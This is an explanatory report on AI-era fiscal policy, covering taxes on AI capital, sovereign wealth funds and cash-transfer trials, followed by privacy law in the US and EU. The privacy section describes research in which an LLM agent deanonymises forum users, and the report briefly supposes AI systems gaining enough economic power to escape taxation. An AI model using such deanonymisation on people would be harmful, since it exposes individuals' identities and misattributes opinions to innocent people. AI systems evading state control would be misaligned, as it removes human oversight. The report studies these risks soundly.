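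Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax to a tax on the ordinary return on savings, because the cost of taxing returns builds up over time. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $4,320 in 30 years. If the government takes two-fifths of each year's return, the money grows at 3% and reaches only about $2,430. People who expect this have less reason to save, which leaves companies with less to invest. A constant consumption tax takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later.

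Poor people usually spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax alone would also take a larger share of it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. With a 25% tax and a $10,000 payment, someone who buys goods worth $20,000 pays $5,000 in tax and gains $5,000 overall, while someone who buys goods worth $400,000 pays $100,000 in tax and loses $90,000 overall.

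Consumption tax rates would have to be high. The United States collects about 25% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in taxes, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all of this from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%. The highest standard rate of VAT in the European Union is Hungary's 27%. Higher rates would encourage evasion and lead people to do more for themselves instead of buying services. A sudden increase would also hit retired people, who paid income tax on the money they saved and would now pay more tax when they spend it.

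Governments could tax economic rents more heavily without discouraging investment, because a rent is income above what the owner needed to make the investment worthwhile. A landowner in central London, for example, can't respond to a tax by making less land. Some of the profits of dominant AI companies may also be rents, but officials would find it hard to tell how much. A large profit might come from market power, or it might be a fair reward for taking a risk that ruined most of the company's rivals.

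### Harvesting AI capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems hold most of the capital and invest its returns in more computers, power stations and projects of their own. Little of this becomes human consumption, so a consumption tax would raise little from it. The government would have to tax the capital directly, deciding each year how much to take and how much to leave to grow.

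Suppose AI systems have $100 trillion of capital, which grows to $120 trillion in a year after covering the systems' own needs. The government taxes the $120 trillion and gives the revenue to people to spend, and the rest becomes the next year's capital. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less to tax later. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. At that rate, people would receive $4.8 trillion, leaving $115.2 trillion to grow.

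How fast the capital grows doesn't affect this result because two effects cancel out. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer in the future, so they need today's sacrifices less. If people care more about a steady standard of living, the second effect is stronger. In that case, with capital growing by 20% a year, Korinek and Lockwood put the best rate at about 11%.

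This calculation assumes that people could still tax AI systems. A government that had lost economic power to AI systems might be unable to collect any tax, and the model does not include a way to prevent that.

### Taxes on computing, tokens and robots

Some proposals would tax the most visible parts of the AI economy. A compute tax would fall on chips and data centres, and a robot tax on machines. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep both for the second stage, because in the first stage these taxes would discourage investment that makes goods cheaper. A token tax would fall on the small units of text that language models produce. It works like a consumption tax if only people using AI for personal use pay it. If architects also paid it, their plans would cost more, and their clients would pay VAT on a price that already included the token tax.

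In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists Anthropic's research institute among his affiliations, and a compute tax would be expensive for Anthropic. But the argument against taxing tools of production is much older than the company; Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published the standard version in 1971. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have also argued for an exception. While people still do much of the work, a robot tax may be worthwhile if it leads inventors to design machines that assist workers instead of replacing them.

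### The American budget over 30 years

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, study a nearer future. They start from the official projection that American federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years, and estimate how four scenarios would change that projection.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
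|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | None | Does not apply | 175% of GDP |
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Job losses, but new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

AI improves the government's finances in every scenario, even the one in which it permanently displaces workers. In that scenario, extra growth is twice as large as in the others, but debt is no lower than in the previous two because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of the extra capital income, while the richest fifth of households pay an average rate of 25.9%. Taxing the extra capital income at that higher rate would bring debt to 81%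 of GDP.

Some of the improvement may not happen, because 30 of the 39 percentage points in the shared-growth scenario come from assuming that federal spending grows more slowly than the economy. Congress has not usually allowed that for long. Pensioners, for example, would fall behind workers and would probably vote for politicians who promised to stop it.

Korinek and Lockwood's results matter most if wages become a small part of national income, which may never happen. Until then, a country could raise a good deal of money from existing taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who would raise the top rates of income and corporate tax and end a rule that lets heirs escape tax on gains made before they inherited. These changes would require an act of Congress but no new agency.

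### Cash, public funds and private shares

A universal basic income pays everyone cash regularly. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest. Whether such a payment is feasible depends on how much AI adds to the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, AI adds about $10.9 trillion to annual output, so the payment would take roughly half of the gain. In their substantial scenario, AI adds about $2.8 trillion, so the country would have to take the rest of the money from existing incomes or programmes.

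Replacing existing benefits with an equal payment would also leave some people worse off. Much of today's spending goes to people who are old, disabled or raising children, and the change would move money from them to healthy adults without children.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. A basic income gives the least, since people control the capital only as voters. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote them. Universal basic capital goes further by giving each person income-earning assets of their own.

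The difference would matter if an AI company moved from California to Singapore. People on a basic income would depend on their government's ability to keep taxing the company. A public fund that owned shares in the company would receive dividends wherever it went, and so would individual shareholders, even if their own government had become hostile to them. Trammell and Ho extend the range in both directions, from philanthropy, in which the owners of robots choose to give, to citizens owning machines that they could physically switch off.

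The case for giving people control starts from the history of democracy. Industrial employers needed literate workers who lived close together, and such workers could organise strikes. If robots did all the work, most people would lose that source of power and might later lose their benefits. Trammell and Ho also give a good reason to doubt that the benefits would end, which is that rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. The comparison is imperfect, since most pensioners once worked and nearly everyone hopes to become one, but it shows that people support one another for reasons other than economic usefulness.

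Even if ownership makes people safer, the state could pay a basic income and let them buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho see three possible reasons not to leave share-buying to individuals. Many people would save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, including those who never bought a share, against a few very rich owners. And a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't invest in.

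No form of payment would replace everything people get from a job. Dynan and colleagues report that 67% of 12,000 Americans surveyed thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% preferred a monthly payment to every adult.

### Cash-transfer trials

The best American evidence on regular cash payments comes from Eva Vivalt and colleagues. They randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. In results published in 2024, people who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, were two percentage points less likely to have a job and earned about $1,500 a year less. The $12,000 a year they received still left them much better off. Sam Altman,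 the head of OpenAI, helped pay for the study.

Finland found no such decline. In 2017 and 2018, it paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep the money if they found work. In the second year, they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, and they were more satisfied with their lives. But the government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits during the trial, so the small increase in work is hard to interpret.

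A trial in Kenya suggests that people use payments differently when they are confident the money will continue. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared villages where adults received about $22 a month for two years with villages where the charity GiveDirectly had promised the same amount for twelve years. After two years, neither group was working less overall. People with the longer promise were more likely to start businesses, often by pooling their payments so that each member in turn received a large sum.

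These trials give good evidence that modest payments don't make most people stop working. But none covered a whole country or was funded by taxing the surrounding population, so they can't show what paying everyone $15,000 a year would do to prices, wages or taxes. If AI had already reduced the demand for workers, a small drop in the number of people who wanted jobs would be less of a problem.

### Alaska's fund

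Alaska has paid almost all its residents a yearly dividend from its permanent fund since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into the fund, and legislators can't spend the principal without another amendment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people chose to work less, while residents' extra spending created jobs for others.

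The dividend has been much less secure than the fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that legislators must approve each dividend like any other spending. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would create a similar fund from shares in AI companies. The first dividend was also $1,000, or more than $3,000 in today's money.

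Alaska's fund has over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident. A 5% payout would be around $6,000 each. Legislators now spend most of the annual withdrawal on public services, which also benefit residents but don't give them cash. Protecting a fund's capital in the constitution therefore does not guarantee anyone an income from it.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled his bill on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with over $200 million a year in receipts from advanced AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, and its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 50%. Large companies that also did other business would have to split off their AI operations first.

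Senator Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's initial value and proposes to pay out 5% of it each year:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 per person

This would replace less than 3% of a former call-centre agent's $40,000 pay. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives a monthly figure in its headline, but monthly payments of that size would cost over $4 trillion a year and use up the fund in less than two years.

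The bill is less generous than the senator's announcement. It authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value, minus running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress would still have to vote for the money, as Alaska's legislature does, and could spend none of it on direct payments.

It's also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, and many fast-growing companies pay small dividends or none. If the companies paid out 0.5% of their value each year, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. The government could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

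A seven-member commission would vote the shares and place directors on company boards. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency. Directors could put these aims ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit from other shareholders. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most decisions but would often need support from private shareholders to pass its own proposals.

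The bill had no cosponsors when Fortune (2026) reported on it in June. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

President Trump has also suggested that the government take stakes in AI companies, according to Fortune, though the White House has not given details. His commerce secretary reportedly favours a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would put shares into Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that grew at 5% a year above inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. Universal basic capital on this scale would therefore provide a small lump sum rather than an income.

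### Proposals from AI companies

OpenAI published its own ideas in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. They include a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in both AI companies and the many firms that use AI, but OpenAI leaves governments and companies to decide how to finance it. Financing is the most contentious question, and the Sanders bill at least answers it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory".

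Tech Policy Press objects that such a fund would tie social programmes to the success of the AI industry. Citizens who relied on its returns might oppose rules that reduced AI companies' profits. That opposition would benefit OpenAI, whatever its motives.

Anthropic's plan, which Amodei presented alongside the company's testing rules, ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, they include wage insurance, training grants and wider access to investment accounts like the Trump Accounts. Such accounts can now hold only index funds, but Anthropic would let them own stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and help people with basic needs. It would consider a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or other ways of sharing ownership, along with new taxes to pay for them, only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

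This order avoids expensive commitments before anyone knows whether they are needed. It also postpones the measures that would cost AI companies most. Anthropic says it is willing to help pay for its recommendations, and has pledged $350 million, about $1 per American, for research and a fellowship programme. The Sanders bill overstates Anthropic's position by naming it as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. In 2025 Anthropic listed such funds among nine categories of ideas to explore, and said it did not know which policies would prove best.

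Google DeepMind launched a research institute in September 2026 to debate what should follow human-level AI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). One of the institute's essays, *Economic Policy for AGI* by company economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), evaluates eleven policies by how they would affect people's welfare and democratic power, whether they would work in different economic futures, and how easily a government could put them into practice. These criteria can conflict. For example, ownership may give people more power than a benefit does, but a government could increase an existing benefit much sooner.

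A related Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies and favours a gradual strategy built around a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a person earns more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 30 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no job would receive $12,000, someone earning $20,000 would receive $6,000, and payments would stop at $40,000. This costs less than an equal payment to everyone, but officials have to track people's earnings. AI agents evaluated the policies, so the paper's ranking is a weaker guide than trials with real people.

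| Proposal | Who would pay | Proposer's interest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Owners of AI companies with over $200 million in receipts | A senator who has long campaigned against concentrated wealth | Unveiled in June 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Might receive investment from the fund and political support from its beneficiaries | Discussion document |
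| Anthropic's three tiers | Government, with new taxes in the worst case | Sells AI that may displace workers; would owe some of any new tax on AI | Published recommendations |
| Google DeepMind's policy studies | Depends on the policy | Google would have to split off its AI business and give up half of it under the Sanders bill | Essay and research paper |

### What if AI companies are overvalued?

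The $7 trillion estimate depends on share prices that reflect investors' expectations that AI will be very profitable. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq share index lost 78% of its value in less than three years. A similar fall would reduce the Sanders fund to about $1.5 trillion and its payout to around $225 a person.

Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses. The government would lose none of its own money, because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but families that had come to depend on the payout would receive smaller payments. Alaska reduces this risk by basing its withdrawal on the fund's average value over five years, while the Sanders bill would average the value over only one.

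Korinek and Lockwood see the variation in returns as an advantage. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people keep their jobs and go on paying tax. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should pay well just as tax revenue from wages falls. A fund could therefore act as insurance even if nobody knew which outcome to expect.

A fund would be better insurance if it owned more than AI companies. The gains from a general-purpose technology may go mostly to the businesses that use it, particularly if competition between AI developers keeps prices low. HarbourLine, the imaginary call-centre company, gains $45 million a year from AI but would owe nothing under the Sanders bill because it trains no models. A diversified fund, such as the one OpenAI suggests, could own part of companies like HarbourLine. Ordinary corporate tax already takes a share of their profits.

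### Would owners leave or invest less?

Heavy taxes on capital encourage owners to move it abroad. Dynan and colleagues warn that a country acting alone will raise less revenue and do more damage to its own growth than if it acted with others. International agreements are hard to maintain. More than 130 countries backed a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions.

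Public ownership has an advantage when a company moves abroad, because a shareholder keeps its stake. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also includes rules to stop companies from escaping the tax by moving offshore. These rules would cover a company that kept its managers in the United States or kept most of its old shareholders. They would do little about an engineer who starts a new company in Toronto.

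In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth does not discourage investment, because owners have already invested. Korinek and Lockwood doubt that governments can rely on this. Investors who have seen one such tax will expect another, and many people would consider it expropriation. The tax in the Sanders bill also isn't really a one-time tax. Every company that later passed $200 million in receipts would have to hand over half of its shares, and any company that issued new shares afterwards would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

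Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the Treasury already owns half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth exactly $10 billion. It also gives the Treasury matching shares, so private investors still own half of the company, which is now worth $110 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion of that $55 billion private half, leaving the original private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion.

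A company that could build the data centre from its profits would avoid this penalty, because the Treasury would bear half the cost and receive half the benefit. Established companies can often do that, but young ones usually have to sell shares. The bill could therefore protect the largest companies from new competitors. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also argues that the $200 million threshold would probably cover many companies besides the industry's leaders. Congress could remove much of the problem by exempting shares sold to raise money for investment.

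### Could the government own AI companies and still regulate them?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that it could not do so neutrally. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, he points out that the government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them. He also rejects the comparison with Alaska and Norway, whose funds came from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs and computer code. That is a reasonable argument for some public claim on their profits, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half.

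The conflict of interest would be serious, because a safety agency that delayed a profitable model might also reduce the next payment to every voter. But governments already have a smaller version of this problem. The United States takes a share of corporate profits through a 21% tax, and few people think it should stop inspecting factories for that reason.

Norway limits the conflict by keeping its fund's investments abroad and its holdings small. The fund can't own more than 10% of the voting shares in a company, and it doesn't run the businesses it invests in. The Sanders bill does the opposite because the senator wants public control of AI as well as income from it. Reason objects that the bill would create a whole new regulatory system. To limit abuse, the bill would require the commission to publish its votes and forbid it to coordinate competing companies. The president could remove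 commissioners only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions with similar protection.

Congress could separate the two aims by using a fund with non-voting shares to collect income and a regulator to handle safety. This would follow Tinbergen's rule that each policy goal needs its own tool. The fund's managers would then have one job, and the public could judge them on it.

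### Could a later government stop the payments?

Cash benefits can disappear quickly. In 2021 Congress paid most American parents up to $300 a month for each child. The payments ended after six months because the Senate did not renew them, and other pandemic aid ended around the same time. Child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022 on the Census Bureau's broader measure.

Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would be harder to reverse than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling a large public stake would face more legal and political obstacles. People may also see dividends as income they are entitled to, and companies that avoid taxes still want to reward their shareholders. Alaska's experience supports part of this argument, since its fund has lasted fifty years, though politicians have repeatedly reduced the dividend.

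Individual ownership doesn't guarantee that the sharing will last either. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people immediately sold their vouchers for very little, and managers and rich investors built up large stakes. A government could prevent this by forbidding sales, but people would then have less control over their capital. A government could also take the assets back, as Poland did in 2014 when it transferred about half of the assets in its private pension funds to the state.

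Some cash benefits have lasted much longer. American retirees have received Social Security every month since 1940, and politicians rarely propose to cut it. It has tens of millions of recipients, many of whom vote, and workers believe they have earned it through their contributions. A new benefit for everyone would have even more recipients, but they might not feel they had earned it. If AI weakened democracy, as Trammell and Ho fear, neither a benefit's popularity nor a legal title to shares would protect recipients much.

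Timing matters more for sharing ownership than for paying benefits. Dynan and colleagues warn that if governments wait until most income goes to capital, the owners of capital may be powerful enough to prevent any sharing. They suggest the government could start buying a modest number of shares now, or pass a law that would begin purchases automatically when capital's share of income passed a set level. The law would cost nothing if AI's effects turned out to be small. But investors would probably notice rising profits before official statistics recorded them, so the government would have to pay much more for the same shares by the time its purchases began.

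## Why can personal data escape rules written for one sector or one risk?

Privacy law might stop an insurer from guessing which of its customers are ill, depending on who holds the information, but none of the plans for sharing AI's profits would. American federal privacy law mostly regulates particular kinds of organisation, such as clinics, banks and schools, so its protection often ends when information passes from one kind to another. AI makes it easier to move information between them, and it helps companies work out facts that nobody gave them.

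Separate rules for each sector have a sensible basis. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where people shared it, an idea she called contextual integrity. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist but not with her employer. Rules written for clinics can protect that expectation as long as the information stays in clinics.

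### Four ways in which AI weakens privacy

AI makes it easier to combine records from different sectors, but the danger predates today's models. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital records that a state agency had released without names. Only one voter had the governor's postal code, birth date and sex, so she could pick out his medical record. An average American postal code has about 10,000 residents, but there are about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date for people under 80, so most residents are the only person in their postal code with their combination.

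Sweeney needed records arranged in columns, but language models can also draw on ordinary writing. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how AI agents, which search and act with little supervision, cheaply gather scattered public facts into a profile of one person. It also found that people felt violated and helpless when this happened, even though each fact was already public.

A second threat is inference, working out undisclosed facts about a person from other data. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as age, income and place of residence. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, the writer never named Melbourne but complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with the city.

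Companies can also reuse old data for new purposes. Since May 2025 Meta has trained AI on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram, including posts from years before ChatGPT existed. Sometimes the new purpose is someone else's. American judges have ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers that are suing it over copyright.

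People now give AI assistants access to their email, calendars and files. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on these assistants, points out that they can leak information through database searches, stored memories and messages to other assistants, as well as through their answers. The survey found no benchmark that tests an assistant across all these channels under a single privacy policy.

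Narrower tests show that assistants have trouble judging what is relevant. *PiSAs* (2026) tested AI systems that serve several people at once. On average, the systems wrongly passed on 53.0% of details that looked useful for a task but should not have affected it, and 35.9% of private details that came attached to necessary information. They passed on only 1.6% of clearly unrelated personal facts. An assistant rescheduling a meeting would probably not mention its owner's divorce, but it might say that she can't come on Tuesday because of chemotherapy.

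Even a discreet AI assistant may reveal private information. *InferPriv* (2026) studies whether the everyday messages that assistants write for people contain clues from which the recipient can infer sensitive facts. For example, a colleague may guess a diagnosis from an email that asks for a chair near the toilets, a late start and no alcohol at dinner, even though the email doesn't mention one.

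### An experiment in naming anonymous accounts

Staab and his colleagues inferred people's traits. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also find a person's name. The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew who the users were because each had linked their account to a LinkedIn profile. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, and asked an AI agent with web access to identify the users.

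The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67% of its targets. It named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The researchers also built a system for matching two large sets of profiles. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, while an older statistical method linked 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from having a model compare the likeliest candidates. But at the same accuracy, it found only 2.8% of matches when linking Reddit users across different film communities.

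Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that 67% is too high an estimate for accounts in general, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are probably careless about anonymity. They also ran a more realistic test on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to correctly identify nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

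Lermen and colleagues argue that AI has mainly reduced the work needed to identify someone. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but would have needed hours for each person and so would have saved the effort for important targets. Making identification easier also allows mistakes to affect more people. If someone ran the agent on 10,000 similar accounts, it would attach the wrong name to about 740 of them, and some innocent people might be blamed for a stranger's opinions.

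### One diagnosis in American law

Suppose a woman who lives in a state without a general privacy law learns from her doctor that she has epilepsy. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers the clinic's record of her diagnosis. The clinic may share the record for treatment, billing and its own management, and with the police in some circumstances, but it generally can't sell the record without her written permission.

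At home, a patient pastes her test results into a consumer chatbot and asks whether she can still drive. HIPAA applies to health care providers, health insurers, data clearinghouses and the contractors that handle records for them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually none of these, so HIPAA usually doesn't protect what she typed. It would have if her clinic had provided the same chatbot under a contract.

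The main federal law covering the chatbot conversation is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023, for example, the prescription discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising companies and failing to report it. The FTC has a harder time pursuing a company that openly reserves the right to share such information.

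A data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, could learn about her epilepsy without seeing the conversation. A free app she uses to record her seizures might pass the information on through its advertising software, or the broker might infer her condition from what she buys. For a study published in 2023, Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, asked brokers for data on Americans' mental health, and 11 were willing to sell it. One offered 5,000 aggregated records for $275.

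The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits the use of medical information in decisions about credit and jobs, but it usually doesn't cover marketing lists. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed bringing more data brokers under the act in December 2024 and withdrew the proposal five months later. A 2024 law forbids brokers to sell sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A broker might therefore be free to sell a patient's diagnosis to a marketing firm in Chicago but not to one controlled by China.

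Government agencies can also buy personal data. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. Agencies have argued that this requirement does not apply when they buy data on the open market. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had searched purchased phone location data without warrants.

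Amodei wants Congress to close this "data broker loophole". He argues that AI makes purchased data much more revealing because it can infer intimate details about every citizen from widely available information, and that lawmakers did not foresee this when they wrote existing civil liberties law. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data for which they would otherwise need a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

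| Who holds the diagnosis | Main federal law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | HIPAA | Ends when the patient copies the record into an app of her own |
| Consumer chatbot company | Federal Trade Commission Act | Works best against companies that break their own promises |
| Data broker | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Usually leaves out marketing lists |
| Government agency | Fourth Amendment | Agencies claim they can buy data without a warrant |

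A safety test of the chatbot would find nothing wrong. Testers examine the model before the woman types anything into it, and it later gives her a clear answer about driving, as it should. She lost her privacy because of later decisions by an app maker, a broker and a government agency, some of which may not have used AI at all.

Testers could add a privacy test, but they would have to choose the right one. *Position* (2025), a review of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, concludes that researchers have given too much attention to whether models repeat their training data word for word. A model could pass a test for such repetition and still be excellent at inferring personal information. Making it worse at inference would also make it less useful, because doctors use much the same skill to connect a patient's symptoms.

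### The same diagnosis in Europe

The European Union's general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. If the woman lived in Lyon, it would cover her clinic, the chatbot company and the broker. Each would need one of six legal grounds for using her data, such as her consent, a contract with her or a "legitimate interest" that her interests do not outweigh. Because health data are especially sensitive, each would also have to meet a stricter condition. For a broker, this would normally be her explicit consent.

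Two GDPR principles directly limit the movement of data. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for a stated purpose and not use them later for an incompatible one. Data minimisation allows it to use only the data it needs for that purpose. A pharmacy that holds customers' addresses to deliver their epilepsy medicine can't simply sell them as a list of people with epilepsy.

People also have rights against every organisation that holds their data. They can ask for a copy, correct mistakes, object to some uses and often demand deletion. They have some protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied that protection to a German credit bureau whose automated scores largely determined whether banks would lend.

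European law covers many inferences as well. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Lithuania had to follow the rules on sensitive data if it published the name of an official's partner online, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, HarbourLine, the fictional call-centre company, would usually need callers' explicit consent in Europe to guess their health from their voices, and few people would knowingly give that consent to a company that wanted to reduce their refunds.

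Each member state has an independent data protection authority for all sectors, and Germany also has regional ones. The authorities can order an organisation to stop using data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

However, the GDPR has a gap at the last step, when government agencies buy personal data. A separate EU directive governs the police, and EU data protection law does not cover national security. The rules for agencies' purchases therefore differ from country to country, though a broker that sold them a list of people with epilepsy would have to justify the sale under the GDPR.

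### AI cases under the GDPR

The best-known case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italians' data. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy for about a month and restored it after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

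The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the judge ruled that the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's training had been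 lawful.

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. It has no European office, so national authorities could each act against it. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. They have struggled to collect the money. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, fined Clearview £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, but a higher tribunal restored the regulator's jurisdiction in October 2025 and sent the case back.

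Privacy law can also permit what its supporters hoped it would prevent. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In May 2025 the court refused in a preliminary ruling, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest and had given people a way to object. Ireland's data protection authority had earlier persuaded Meta to delay the training and add safeguards. In 2024, X agreed to stop using certain European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok after the Irish authority took it to court.

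These cases suggest that European authorities have achieved more through quick orders and negotiation than through fines. Italy's ban led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks, while the fine came more than a year and a half later and was later overturned. But a negotiated change leaves the law unclear for the next company. Canadian regulators, by contrast, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

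### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. One part has already amended the AI Act, but the proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

The most contentious proposal was to change the definition of personal data so that information with no name attached would no longer count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the people in it, even if somebody else could. The EU's member states rejected this in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that European data protection regulators had warned that the change would significantly narrow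 the law.

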